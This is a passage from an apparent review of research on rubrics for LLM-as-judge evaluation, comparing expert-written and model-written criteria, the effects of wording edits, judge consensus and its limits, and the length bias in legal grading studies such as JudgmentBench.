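The bank also may not have learned what matters in each subject. Coding, science and maths make up 48% of RubricBench, but of the 45,693 times Sun and colleagues counted a criterion as active on the benchmark, only 34 involved criteria specific to those subjects. A single criterion per question was enough for 81.5% accuracy.

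One explanation is that the bank learned a general tendency, such as penalising padding, that works well on pairs in which the worse answer is often longer. A rule that always picks the shorter answer would be a useful control. HelpSteer3 is also one of RubricBench's sources. Sun and colleagues removed examples with overlapping text, but the remaining ones may still reflect the same annotators' tastes. On the general benchmarks, the learned criteria did about as well as no rubric (87.2% against 87.0%), whereas self-written rubrics made results worse.

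The gap between the learned criteria and the human rubrics was again largest on safety, at 83.8% versus 92.5%. HelpSteer3 has few pairs in which one answer rightly refuses, and the bank has only 33 safety criteria. Medicine and law could have the same problem, since the most serious errors may be rare in the training pairs.

The method also needs people to choose between tens of thousands of answers. For a medical rubric, those people would presumably have to be physicians. These physicians would no longer write criteria, but the model would still learn from their judgment.

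### When experts preferred the automatic rubric

Some evidence also favours model-built rubrics. Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, studied ScholarQA-CS2, a benchmark for systems that search the scientific literature and write long reports on computer science questions. For each question's rubric, Claude Opus 4 extracts important points from a pool of reports on that question, and a later step merges them.

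The researchers compared these pooled rubrics with human-written ones from an earlier benchmark and with rubrics that a model wrote from its own knowledge. Five experts, four in computer science and one in mathematics, each picked five questions close to their expertise. For each question, they ranked three reports and then the three rubrics. The pooled rubrics won 70% of their pairwise comparisons, the model's unaided rubrics 40% and the human-written ones 28%.

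This result measures something different from RubricBench's, though the two appear to conflict. Hwang and colleagues asked the experts to consider coverage of important content, comprehensiveness and usability. Two of these favour a longer list, so a person who writes down only the essential points may lose even with a rubric that is better for grading. More importantly, no judge graded the reports with each rubric, so the comparison doesn't show which rubric brings a judge closer to experts.

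In a separate experiment, Hwang and colleagues compared the judge's scores under the pooled rubrics with experts' ratings of how well each report covered what they expected. The rank correlation was 0.49 on questions near the experts' fields and 0.21 on questions the experts had written about their own research. Perhaps pooled reports contain what is generally known about a topic, while a specialist expects more. But the evidence for this difference is weak, because plain agreement was about the same in both cases (58% and 60%) and there were only 60 and 75 comparisons. There are also no such figures for the human-written rubrics, so we still can't say which kind of rubric works better.

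The preference for pooled rubrics still matters because a model with access to several reports can probably list a topic's relevant content more completely than a person writing from memory. In RubricBench, the model had only the instruction, and the most damaging omissions from its rubrics were often criteria about how to respond, such as whether to refuse, ask a question or admit that the task is impossible.

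### Reusing physicians' criteria

In *Health-SCORE*, Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues (2026) reuse experts' criteria so that experts need to write them less often. They took the criteria physicians wrote for HealthBench's clinical paperwork tasks and used a text-similarity model to group those that express the same principle. For example, "Don't invent laboratory results" and "report the patient's symptoms accurately" were merged into one criterion against making up clinical information. Experts then revised the groups, leaving 29 reusable criteria. Two experts from the research lab checked 500 of the assignments and judged 95% of them correct.

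For a new conversation, a model rates the relevance of each of the 29 criteria and keeps about 11. Scores on the physicians' original criteria were lower without this step. Qwen3-8B scored 0.345 when guided by the selected criteria but only 0.051 when guided by all 29. GPT-5 scored 0.597 with the selected criteria and 0.486 with all 29.

In another comparison with Qwen3-8B, criteria that GPT-4.1 wrote for each conversation scored 0.321, and a general instruction to be helpful scored 0.278. The model-written criteria therefore achieved about 64% of the gain from the condensed criteria, a much larger share than most judges' own rubrics achieved in RubricBench. But this test differs from RubricBench's because it measures the quality of the answers a model writes when guided by the criteria, not how closely a judge agrees with physicians. A criterion can improve an answer by prompting the model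 to use information it already has.

Condensing the criteria also removes medical content. One of the 29 is that the response "should include the correct differential diagnoses", meaning the list of conditions that could explain the symptoms. A physician writing for a particular patient would name those conditions. With the condensed criterion, the judge has to know them already, which brings back the problem that reference answers solved. Another criterion is that the answer should provide a combination therapy. This may have been right for the patients in the original conversations, but it can't be a general rule of medicine, so the selection step has to leave it out when it doesn't apply.

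### The part that still needs an expert

In the 2024 study *Comparing Criteria Development Across Domain Experts, Lay Users, and Models in Large Language Model Evaluation*, Szymanski and colleagues recommended involving experts early while also using the complementary strengths of lay users and models.

The newer results make that division more specific. A model can turn an instruction's explicit requirements into checkable criteria, group existing criteria, and choose which ones apply to a new case. With good sources, it can also list relevant content, possibly better than a person can.

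A model that writes its own criteria has not been shown to reliably supply requirements that nobody stated, or to decide which requirements should outweigh others. Support Vector Rubrics came closest, but it had to learn from thousands of human choices and still missed many of the unstated requirements. The condensed medical criteria kept the physicians' general principles but not their priorities, because every selected criterion counted equally in training. They also left the case-specific facts to the judge.

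The size of this loss in medicine or law is unknown. In none of these experiments were the same answers graded with both a model judge's own rubric and a physician's or lawyer's, and the verdicts then compared with those of other physicians or lawyers. Until someone does this, it seems sensible to have a model draft the criteria and ask an expert which ones don't matter and what would make an otherwise good answer unacceptable.

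## Which changes to a rubric's wording bring judges closer to experts?

Even when an expert chooses the right criteria, judges can interpret the wording differently. For example, the earlier criterion about seeking urgent care if symptoms get worse leaves unclear whether naming one symptom, such as trouble breathing, is enough. Several researchers have changed a rubric's wording or presentation while keeping its content roughly fixed, which shows how much of the gap between judges and people comes from the text.

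### Examples, context and separate calls

*Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) tested rubric edits on two tasks. The first was grading school essays on three topics, which people had scored for overall quality and on four or five criteria such as organisation and word choice. The second was checking whether models had followed instructions. For this task, three expert annotators had given each of 250 answers an overall score and answered yes-or-no questions about each part of the instruction. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B then did the same grading with different versions of the rubric, while the human scores stayed fixed.

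For grading by criterion, the researchers compared one call covering all the criteria with a separate call for each. They then kept the separate calls and added three graded examples (strong, middling and weak) and any available background from the human graders' guidelines. The table gives the average change in the rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between the judge and people, calculated from the published figures.

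| Task and judge | Separate calls instead of one | Adding examples and context |
|---|---|---|
| Essays, GPT-4o | +0.003 | +0.052 |
| Essays, Llama | +0.028 | −0.005 |
| Instructions, GPT-4o | +0.297 | +0.007 |
| Instructions, Llama | +0.279 | −0.019 |

Huynh and colleagues conclude that all these edits tend to raise agreement, but the averages show large gains only in particular settings. Asking each question in a separate call helped a lot on the instruction task, where GPT-4o's tau rose from 0.167 to 0.464. When the judges answered all the questions in one call, they leaned heavily towards "yes". On the essays, GPT-4o sometimes did better with a single call, especially on content, the first criterion in the list for two of the topics.

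Examples and context clearly helped only GPT-4o, and only on essays. The gain was largest on the argumentative essay, where GPT-4o's tau for word choice rose from 0.452 to 0.554. On the same essay, adding examples and context significantly lowered Llama's agreement on three of the five criteria. The examples may not have helped on the instruction task because they showed different instructions with different questions, whereas the essay examples answered the same prompt as the essay being graded.

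Explaining each example's score may also matter. The original guidelines for overall scores had 10 to 18 examples per topic. Cutting the examples to three lowered GPT-4o's tau from 0.437 to 0.387 on the argumentative essay, where the original guidelines explained each score, but raised it from 0.629 to 0.644 on another topic, where they didn't. The topics differ in other ways, so this is only weak evidence.

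The evidence on rubric complexity is weaker. Under the overall rubric for the argumentative essay, a judge has to weigh many related qualities at once, and GPT-4o's scores agreed with human scores more closely on four of the five separate criteria than on the overall score. On the two topics with simpler rubrics, agreement was mostly higher for the overall score. But Llama's agreement was highest on the overall score even for the argumentative essay, so the pattern may be specific to GPT-4o.

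How a developer combines the verdicts also affects agreement. On the instruction task, GPT-4o's overall score had a tau of 0.536 with the human overall scores, while the share of questions it answered "yes" to had a tau of 0.474. A plain share counts a trivial requirement as much as a central one. The essay task used a stricter rule, under which one essay beats another only if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one, so a single wrong verdict can undo a comparison. Under this rule, GPT-4o's tau on the argumentative essay was 0.279, or 0.401 with examples and context, compared with 0.437 for its overall score.

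None of these edits can help much where people disagree. On the instruction task, GPT-4o's tau was 0.792 for answers where all three annotators gave the same overall score, 0.559 where only two agreed, and 0.220 where all three differed.

### Short examples and model-written elaboration

*ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of putting examples in the criteria. Its benchmark has 101 requests for long research reports and 2,593 human-written criteria. The writers had strong science or technical backgrounds and chose topics they knew, but they weren't specialists in each topic. Nine annotators graded 303 reports from three systems.

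The original criteria contain short examples in brackets, such as the name of a relevant study or policy. The researchers compared this version with one that had no examples and one that a language model had expanded with qualifiers and more examples. The table gives the judge's macro F1 with the annotators. The figures for the original criteria match the paper's other figures for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the comparison seems to cover only one judge.

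| Reports written by | No examples | Short examples | Expanded by a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.696 | 0.724 | 0.508 |
| Gemini | 0.733 | 0.760 | 0.564 |
| OpenAI | 0.709 | 0.721 | 0.528 |

The short examples raised the judge's score by only 0.01 to 0.03, reported without a margin of error. The expansion lowered it by about 0.2, to not far above the roughly 0.5 expected from random guessing.

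Sharma and colleagues think the model shifted the meaning and emphasis of the criteria. If a criterion requires a report to mention costs, an expanded version might also require figures and a comparison. The annotators presumably graded against the original text, so even a judge that applied the expanded criterion perfectly would disagree with them. The experiment therefore shows that letting a model elaborate can change a rubric's requirements, but not that judges have trouble with long criteria.

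They also argue that partial credit makes grading more ambiguous, although their own scoring scheme allows it. Macro F1 was 0.53 to 0.57 when "partially satisfied" counted as a separate verdict, and 0.72 to 0.76 when they merged it with "not satisfied". This is weak evidence, because merging two categories can only increase the number of matching verdicts, even if the judge is no better.

### Rewriting the criteria on which judges disagree

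When several judges split over a criterion, its wording may allow more than one reading. This suggests a cheap way to repair a rubric: find the contested criteria from the judges' verdicts alone and have a model clarify them. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested this in October 2026 with five judges: Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. The procedure works as follows:

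1. An editor model, also Claude Opus 5.5, splits the rubric for each quality, such as a summary's coherence, into separate clauses. HealthBench's criteria stay as they are.
2. On a fifth of the data, the five judges mark each clause as passed, failed or not applicable, and briefly explain why.
3. For each clause, the researchers calculate how often the ten possible pairs of judges disagree. They select the most contested clauses for each quality, up to five and never more than half.
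4. The editor rewrites each selected clause once, after seeing the answers that split the judges and the judges' reasons. If all five judges passed some answers and failed others, it attaches up to two pairs of these as examples.
5. The judges score the other four-fifths of the data with the new rubric.

Human verdicts are used only in the final comparison. One planned step was to move simple clauses into ordinary code, but the editor found none of the 75 clauses suitable.

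Almost any edit might raise agreement, so Han and Kim added a control in which the editor rewrote the same number of clauses, chosen at random from those not selected. They fixed nine tests in advance but recorded them in their own version-controlled files rather than an external registry. They counted a change in agreement among judges as an effect only if it was at least 0.05 on Krippendorff's alpha and its 95% interval excluded zero.

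The data were 400 news summaries rated by three experts, 1,000 cases from the HealthBench meta-evaluation, and 360 chat replies rated by three annotators. The table shows the effect of rewriting the contested clauses, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| | Among judges, against original | Among judges, against control | With humans, against original |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | +0.069 (0.046 to 0.092) | +0.074 (0.047 to 0.097) | −0.007 (−0.037 to 0.021) |
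| HealthBench | −0.012 (−0.031 to 0.007) | +0.003 (−0.017 to 0.023) | −0.023 (−0.043 to −0.003) |
| Chat replies | +0.027 (0.007 to 0.047) | +0.007 (−0.009 to 0.023) | +0.005 (−0.011 to 0.023) |

On news summaries, rewriting the clauses identified by the judges' disagreement made the judges agree more with each other, while editing other clauses had almost no effect. The rewrites did not bring the judges closer to the experts, although the interval includes gains of up to 0.021 in tau, so a small benefit is possible. On HealthBench, agreement with physicians fell, but the drop was not significant after correction for the nine tests.

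The next table gives the five-judge panel's agreement with people under all six versions of the rubric. The measures differ between columns, so only figures in the same column are comparable.

| Version of the rubric | News summaries (tau) | HealthBench (macro F1) | Chat replies (Spearman) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.501 | 0.681 | 0.730 |
| Split into a list of clauses | 0.480 | 0.681 | 0.730 |
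| Contested clauses rewritten | 0.494 | 0.659 | 0.735 |
| Other clauses rewritten (control) | 0.516 | 0.665 | 0.748 |
| Whole rubric rewritten once | 0.501 | 0.689 | 0.732 |
| Published judging prompt | 0.506 | 0.619 | 0.728 |

On all three datasets, rewriting the contested clauses led to lower agreement with people than rewriting the other clauses. Each difference was small enough to be due to chance, but together they give no reason to expect more consensus to improve accuracy.

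When Han and Kim had the whole rubric rewritten, agreement with people changed by less than 0.01 on every dataset, but in *ResearchRubrics*, having a model expand the rubrics greatly reduced agreement. The results probably differ because Han and Kim told their editor not to add new requirements.

The largest difference in the table comes from HealthBench's official grading prompt, which scored 0.062 below the original wording on the same cases. The cause could be its strict rule about partly met criteria or its instruction to explain each verdict before giving it, but the experiment didn't separate the two.

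Rewriting may have had little chance to help on HealthBench because the editor changed only five of the 34 criteria. Those five covered 15% of the cases, and none had suitable examples to attach. Disagreement among physicians also limits any gain.

This procedure can miss a faulty criterion when judges make the same mistake, because they then don't disagree with each other. One example is a HealthBench criterion that an answer meets only if it *doesn't* ask the user for more information. In a preliminary check, Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that an answer consisting only of questions should fail, then marked the criterion as met. GPT-6 Luna gave the same wrong verdict without an explanation. Han and Kim present this as the kind of ambiguity their method should find, but the criterion wasn't among the five it selected.

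### Why judges can converge without approaching experts

When judges split over the urgent-care criterion, an editor model can't determine from their disagreement which reading the physicians intended. It might rewrite the criterion to require that the answer cover any worsening of symptoms. The judges would then agree with each other but reject answers that the physicians accept.

A simple calculation shows how consensus can make a panel worse. Suppose 40% of the variation in each judge's scores reflects quality as experts see it, 20% reflects a taste the judges share, such as a preference for fluent prose, and 40% is unique to that judge. If these parts are independent, two judges' scores correlate at 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6, and each judge's scores correlate with the experts' view at √0.4, or about 0.63.

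Now suppose a rewritten clause makes every judge misread it in the same way, which moves 10 points of the variation from the part peculiar to each judge to the part they share. The correlation between judges rises to 0.7, while each judge's correlation with the experts stays at 0.63. The five-judge average's correlation with the experts falls from 0.77 to 0.73, because shared errors don't average out.

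*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) found signs of such a shared taste. Three people and five model judges scored each of 1,182 answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. The researchers call the "task quality" criterion objective because it covers constraints that a reader can verify, and they call the other two criteria subjective. The table gives average correlations between pairs of scorers.

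| Criterion | Two judges | Two people | Judge and person | Judge–person as share of person–person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 | 88% |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 | 58% |
| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 | 66% |

On the two subjective criteria, judges agreed with each other about as well as people agreed with each other, but judges agreed much less with people. If judges differed from people only through random error, all three levels of agreement would be about the same, so the judges must share something that people don't. On the objective criterion, most of this difference disappears, presumably because verifiable constraints leave less room for a shared taste.

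The "geometry" in the title comes from treating each scorer's ratings as an arrow. The correlation between two scorers sets the angle between their arrows, so a correlation of 1 is 0° and a correlation of 0 is 90°. The researchers use this to test whether adding judges turns the panel's average towards the human direction. On linguistic acceptability, a single judge correlated at about 0.25 with the average of two people, while a third person correlated at about 0.43. An unlimited panel of such judges would reach about 0.40, by extrapolation. On task quality, two judges were enough to match the third person.

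Mukherjee and colleagues stress that no panel reaches the human level on the subjective criteria, but 0.40 is close to 0.43, so averaging helps considerably. This test favors the judges, because it compares an unlimited number of them with one person.

The contrast between objective and subjective criteria rests on a single objective criterion, and it isn't obvious that hallucinations are subjective. A grader with the sources could, in principle, check whether an answer invents facts. Experts writing a rubric may find it more useful to ask whether the grader can verify a criterion from the material it is given than whether the criterion is objective.

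### Dropping contested criteria instead

Disagreement among judges can also serve to remove criteria. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CalibratedRubric*, calculate how "measurable" each criterion is from the number of answers on which all the judges agree:

$$\text{measurability} = \frac{1 + n_{\text{agree}}}{2 + n_{\text{total}}}$$

If the judges are unanimous on 17 of 20 answers, the criterion scores 18/22, or 0.82. With 15 of 20, it scores 0.73. At the strictest setting, the method drops every criterion below 0.80 and takes a majority vote on the rest.

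On the legal tasks in JudgmentBench, filtering the criteria raised the panel's kappa with human graders from 0.604 to 0.743. This gain isn't comparable with Han and Kim's much smaller one, because filtering removes criteria from the calculation without changing any verdicts. Average agreement rises if the judges did badly on the removed criteria. Chen and colleagues don't report how many legal criteria were kept, but in two sets of finance tasks, fewer than half were.

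The signal was also a weak predictor of agreement with human graders. Measurability correlated with agreement at only 0.127 in the legal tasks, where humans set the standard, compared with 0.56 to 0.59 in the finance tasks, where the standard was a set of model verdicts. The legal judges were also too lenient, marking 56% to 63% of criteria as met, compared with 47% for the human graders. A filter based on disagreement can't remove leniency that the judges share. With only two judges, as in the HealthBench test, the method brought no gain.

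Dropping a criterion avoids the risk that an editor will choose the wrong reading, and it may work well when ranking models using a long rubric with many overlapping criteria. But dropping a criterion that describes a serious fault is dangerous. If judges disagree about whether an answer gives an adequate warning, removing that criterion means they no longer check for the warning at all.

### What an expert can do differently

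Han and Kim suggest using disagreement between judges to find ambiguous clauses, then using human verdicts or the original instructions to decide what those clauses mean. An expert can do this soon after drafting a rubric by having several judges grade a few dozen real answers, then personally deciding what each criterion they disagree on means. For the urgent-care criterion, the editor model lacked one fact, which a physician might add in a minute: "naming one relevant warning sign, such as trouble breathing, is enough".

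Examples like this should come from the same task and show where the line falls between a pass and a fail, with a short reason if the case is close. Making each criterion understandable on its own also helps, because the judge can then grade it in a separate call. Where possible, a criterion should describe something the answer does. For example, giving negative points for "asks the user for more information" is safer than writing a criterion that an answer meets by not asking. If a model edits the wording, the expert should tell it not to add requirements, then check the edited version against the original line by line.

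The expert also needs to grade some answers without seeing the judges' verdicts, including answers on which the judges agree, because that is the only way to catch a mistake all the judges make. A small sample is enough to reveal a criterion that judges read backwards, but it can't show whether an edit has raised agreement with the expert by two percentage points. Detecting a gain that small takes about 2,000 verdicts if the edit changes one verdict in ten.

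## Can a judge match experts on each criterion and still misjudge the whole?

A clearly worded rubric makes a judge more likely to apply each criterion as the rubric's writer intended. But people who grade answers usually want to know which of two answers is better, or whether an answer is good enough to use. Those verdicts also depend on what the rubric leaves out and how its points add up.

### Agreement on single criteria

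In law and finance, model judges apply criteria about as well as experts do. For *PRBench*, Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) had 182 professionals write 1,100 questions like those they or their clients face, along with 19,356 criteria. As in HealthBench, each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points. For a question about how a bank can stay liquid during a market shock, one criterion requires at least three numerical warning signs.

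Two experts and three model judges marked whether answers to 101 of the questions met each criterion. The table shows each judge's average agreement with the two experts and the experts' agreement with each other.

| Grader | Cohen's kappa | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.605 | 0.802 |
| o4-mini | 0.603 | 0.801 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.535 | 0.765 |
| Experts with each other | 0.589 | 0.813 |

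The two best judges are slightly ahead of the experts on kappa but slightly behind on macro F1. However, the experts' kappa is too low to be consistent with their macro F1. When two graders give yes-or-no verdicts on the same items, kappa can't be lower than twice the macro F1 minus 1, which is 0.626 for the experts. Either one figure is wrong or the researchers calculated the two in different ways. If the macro F1 is right, the best judges are about 0.02 behind the experts on kappa instead of slightly ahead, so the difference is small either way.

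Other experts then reviewed each criterion and agreed that 93.9% were accurate and relevant. Such a review can find faulty criteria but is less likely to reveal missing ones.

*LexRubric* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for Chinese law. Its benchmark has 649 questions from legal consultations and exams. Three legal experts marked six models' answers to 50 of them, and the judge, Qwen3.6-27B, agreed with the experts on 79.4% of the criteria (kappa 0.589). The paper gives no matching figure for how closely the experts agreed with each other.

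The judge and the experts also ranked the six models similarly, putting 90% of model pairs in the same order. But the experts' ranking came from the same rubrics as the judge's. If a rubric omits something important or gives a minor point too much weight, both rankings contain the same error, and comparing them can't reveal it.

Nagl lists further results from law:

| Task | Judge with experts | Experts |
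|---|---|---|
| US legal research, single criteria | Kappa 0.71 to 0.73 with the majority of three attorneys | Kappa 0.64 between two attorneys |
| Chinese legal practice | Correlation 0.72 to 0.86, depending on the task | Correlation 0.84 to 0.88 between one expert and the experts' average |
| Korean bar exam questions | Correlation 0.8, or 0.7 on hard questions | Correlation 0.93 on easy questions |
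| German case solutions | Correlation 0.76 with the average of three reviewers | Reliability 0.63 for a single reviewer |

In the first row, the judges had an easier target than the attorneys because they were compared with a majority rather than another individual. A rough correction assumes that verdicts are evenly split and that attorneys make independent mistakes. Under those assumptions, a kappa of 0.64 between two attorneys means that each is right about 90% of the time. A fourth attorney of the same skill would then reach a kappa of about 0.76 with the majority of the other three, slightly higher than the judges' kappa.

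The same kind of correction favours the judge on the German case solutions. With a reliability of 0.63, a fourth reviewer's grades would correlate at about 0.73 with the average of the other three, while the judge's grades correlate at 0.76. On both tasks, the judge is therefore roughly as good as one more expert.

Narrow questions also help experts agree. In another study that Nagl lists, legal experts' agreement on whether an answer was correct rose from 0.77 to 0.88 when they assessed it in separate pieces. But someone must still decide how the pieces combine into a verdict on the whole answer.

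### Attorneys' scores and attorneys' preferences

Testing that last step required answers whose order of quality was known without a rubric or anyone's preferences. *JudgmentBench* therefore used Claude Opus 4.6 to write answers at three levels of quality. The prompt asked for "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" work on six qualities at once: analytical depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, willingness to take a position, and nuance.

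The 30 tasks came from BigLaw Bench, a private collection owned by the legal AI company Harvey. They include drafting a reply to a motion, revising an indemnification clause and preparing a checklist for a share purchase. Legal experts had already written a rubric for each task, and other legal experts had reviewed it.

The graders were 51 attorneys with a median of 10 years' experience. For each task, an attorney received one answer at each level and either scored all three against the rubric's criteria or chose the better answer in each of the three possible pairs. Attorneys alternated between the two methods from task to task, so nobody used both on the same task. This produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 preferences.

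The researchers pooled the attorneys' judgments on each task and compared the resulting order with the intended one. The average rank correlation was 0.908 for the pairwise comparisons and 0.150 for the rubric scores.

For single judgments, the difference is much smaller. An attorney comparing two answers preferred the one from the higher level 66.9% of the time, while that answer had the higher rubric score 54.2% of the time (counting ties as half).

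Pooling explains why the first pair of figures is so much further apart. Each task had about 17 preferences for each pair of levels. If each preference independently favours the higher level 67% of the time, the majority will favour it about 93% of the time. Pooling did little for the rubric scores. The higher level had the larger average score in only 53% to 60% of tasks, depending on the pair of levels, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing.

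These results show that a judge can match experts on every criterion and still misjudge the whole if the rubric's totals don't reflect quality. A judge that reproduced every attorney's verdict on every criterion would have a kappa of 1, but its totals would be the same as the attorneys', so their correlation with the intended order would still be only 0.150.

### Model judges on the same answers

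The researchers also had eight model judges use both methods on these tasks. All eight recovered the intended order better by comparing answers than by scoring them. The table shows, for the attorneys and five of the model judges, how often a single judgment favoured the answer from the higher level.

| Grader | Pairwise comparison | Rubric score |
|---|---|---|
| Attorneys | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.9% | 42.7% |
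| GPT-5.4-mini | 70.2% | 44.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.0% | 46.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.2% | 44.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.0% | 53.3% |

Claude Opus 4.8, the judge, chose the higher-level answer in 89% of pairs, while the attorneys chose it in about 67%. They must therefore have disagreed on at least 22% of pairs, so the judge's much better recovery of the intended order doesn't make it a better substitute for an attorney.

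A simple program that always chose the longer answer would also have picked the one from the higher level in 99.3% of the attorneys' comparisons, more often than any attorney or judge in the table.

The researchers compared the judges' rankings for each task with the attorneys'. GPT-5.4's rankings had a correlation with the attorneys' of 0.375 when both made comparisons and 0.200 when both used the rubric. The smaller GPT-5.4-mini's rankings correlated more closely with the attorneys', at 0.611 and 0.242.

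GPT-5.4-mini may have come closer to the attorneys than GPT-5.4 did partly because it and the attorneys responded to the same surface features. The researchers tried to predict each grader's preferences from length, sentence length, headings and similar features. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, their predictions scored 0.75 for GPT-5.4-mini, 0.67 for the attorneys and 0.57 for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4-mini and the attorneys, whose preferences were the most predictable, also agreed with each other more than any other pair did.

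### How the points lose the order

A rubric can rank one answer above another only if they receive different verdicts on at least one criterion. When the researchers compared the points the attorneys gave to "excellent" and "intermediate" answers, the answers tied on 75.4% of the criteria that award points. The "excellent" answer received more points on 14.1% and fewer on 10.5%.

On a rubric with 13 such criteria, this means that about ten tie, slightly fewer than two favour the better answer, and slightly more than one favours the worse. One unusual verdict or a heavily weighted criterion can easily reverse the order. Some of the opposing verdicts probably come from differences between graders, because the comparison also paired scores from different attorneys.

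Short rubrics leave even less room for scores to differ. The rubrics had between 2 and 26 criteria, and three of them had only two or three. When both answers contain the few facts such a rubric lists, the one with the more careful analysis scores no higher.

The points for merits and faults can also cancel each other out. GPT-5.4 gave the better answers more points for their merits but took more off for their faults. The table shows its averages, with totals calculated from the other two rows.

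| | Intermediate | Good | Excellent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points for merits | 9.4 | 9.9 | 10.3 |
| Deductions | −1.9 | −2.3 | −3.0 |
| Total | 7.5 | 7.6 | 7.3 |

The "excellent" answers therefore had the lowest average total. After pooling, GPT-5.4's rubric scores correlated with the intended order at −0.250, compared with 0.421 for its comparisons.

With the deductions removed, GPT-5.4 scored "excellent" answers above "intermediate" ones on 83% of tasks, up from 37%. It scored "excellent" above "good" on 57%, up from 23%, and "good" above "intermediate" on 73%, up from 50%. The attorneys' results changed much less. Their share rose from 57% to 63% for "excellent" over "intermediate" and from 60% to 63% for "good" over "intermediate", and stayed at 53% for "excellent" over "good". Deductions therefore explain much of the judge's difficulty ranking the answers, but little of the attorneys'.

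The better answers may have lost more points because they were longer and so contained more statements that could be wrong or irrelevant. GPT-5.4 may also have marked faults too readily, but the published averages can't separate these explanations.

Deleting all deductions would be a poor remedy anyway, because in real legal work an answer should clearly lose points for an invented citation. Without deductions, extra text can only gain points. The longer answers in this study were nearly always the ones meant to win, so part of the improvement may be another effect of length.

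A third explanation is that experienced lawyers notice qualities the rubrics don't list, such as how persuasive an argument is. This is plausible, but the attorneys' preferences don't show that such qualities can't be written down, because their rubrics may have omitted them.

### How much of the result is length?

Length and intended quality were almost inseparable, so the attorneys may have preferred the longer answer rather than the better one. To check, the researchers brought back 12 attorneys to judge 300 of their earlier pairs again. The "excellent" answer stayed the same, but Claude Opus 4.6 rewrote the lower-level answer to exceed it by about as many words as it had fallen short. For example, if the "excellent" answer had 2,000 words and the lower-level answer had 1,000, the rewrite would have about 3,000.

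Preference for the "excellent" answer fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. The researchers estimated the contribution of length with a simple model:

$$p_{\text{before}} = 0.5 + Q + L, \qquad p_{\text{after}} = 0.5 + Q - L$$

Here $L$ is the advantage associated with being longer, and $Q$ is the advantage from everything else. Solving the equations gives $L = 13.3$ and $Q = 7.0$ percentage points. Length therefore accounts for about 66% of the original 20.3-point advantage over chance. If the answers were equally long, attorneys would choose the "excellent" one 57.0% of the time.

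This calculation assumes that being longer helps an answer as much as being shorter hurts it, and that rewriting the lower-level answer changed only its length. The second assumption is doubtful. An answer that grows from 1,000 to 3,000 words may cover legal issues it had missed, so attorneys could have good reasons to prefer it. But if the extra words are padding, the rewrite would make the answer worse, and the model would underestimate the effect of length.

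The estimate of $Q$ is also imprecise. Its 95% interval runs from 0.7 to 13.2 points, so the attorneys may have recognised almost nothing besides length, or a fair amount more.

If 57% is right, a single attorney's comparison would favour the "excellent" answer only slightly more often than the rubric scores do (54.2%). Pooling would still help, since a majority of 17 independent judgments would favour that answer about 72% of the time. However, there was no matching test for the rubric scores, which may also depend on length.

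Other results raise doubts about whether the intended order was the right standard. Attorneys with seven years' experience or less chose the higher-level answer in about 74% of comparisons, while those with 20 years or more did so in only 56%. If the levels reflected legal quality, we would expect the most experienced attorneys to choose the higher-level answer at least as often as the others. Senior lawyers may value brevity more, or the difference may be due to chance, since the most experienced group had only seven attorneys.

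The attorneys also agreed with each other very little. For the same task and pair of levels, two attorneys made the same choice 55.3% of the time. If each had independently favoured the higher level 67% of the time, they would have agreed about 56% of the time. So there is no sign that they shared any view of the answers beyond a general preference for the higher level, though they usually saw different versions of the answers, which would hide some real agreement.

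The way the researchers chose the levels may also have helped the comparison method. An attorney with over 30 years' experience reviewed several ways of varying quality and found the prompts realistic. The researchers then confirmed that the levels could be told apart by having GPT-5.4 compare answers in pairs. It ordered the pairs as intended 67% to 69% of the time. They didn't run a similar check with rubric scores before adopting the levels.

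Of the 84 criteria in a sample of five rubrics, 80% corresponded to at least one of the six qualities, but most of those concerned completeness. An answer with more nuance or a firmer conclusion might therefore score only slightly higher. Nagl adds that nobody had tested the rubrics against graded answers. Nagl also notes that real answers differ in which legal issues they cover, which is what rubrics capture best.

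Comparisons still recovered the intended order more often than rubric scores (58% against 45%) when GPT-5.4 graded 1,500 pairs of answers with mixed strengths. This makes it less of a concern that all six qualities rose together in the main study, whereas real answers are usually better in some ways and worse in others.

The comparison method's advantage therefore seems real on these answers, but it is smaller than the gap between 0.908 and 0.150 suggests, and much of it may come from length. The poor result for the supplied rubrics is harder to dismiss, because length doesn't explain why the points experts assigned failed to separate answers meant to differ on six qualities.

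### When the total works

Rubric totals do much better on some law exams. Nagl describes a study of 205 student scripts from four US law school exams. GPT-5's grades correlated with the professor's at 0.66 to 0.80 with only a plain prompt, and at 0.78 to 0.93 with the professor's rubric. With the rubric, GPT-5 did no better comparing scripts in pairs than scoring them.

This result doesn't contradict *JudgmentBench*, where comparison was much better. GPT-5 had the rubric in both conditions here, so the experiment shows only that comparison adds little once the judge has good criteria. It doesn't test comparison without a rubric.

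The rubric may have worked better here for at least two reasons. Students' scripts probably vary more than three versions of an answer from one model, so more criteria will separate them. The rubric also came from the professor whose grades the judge was meant to reproduce, and another professor's rubric might not have worked as well.

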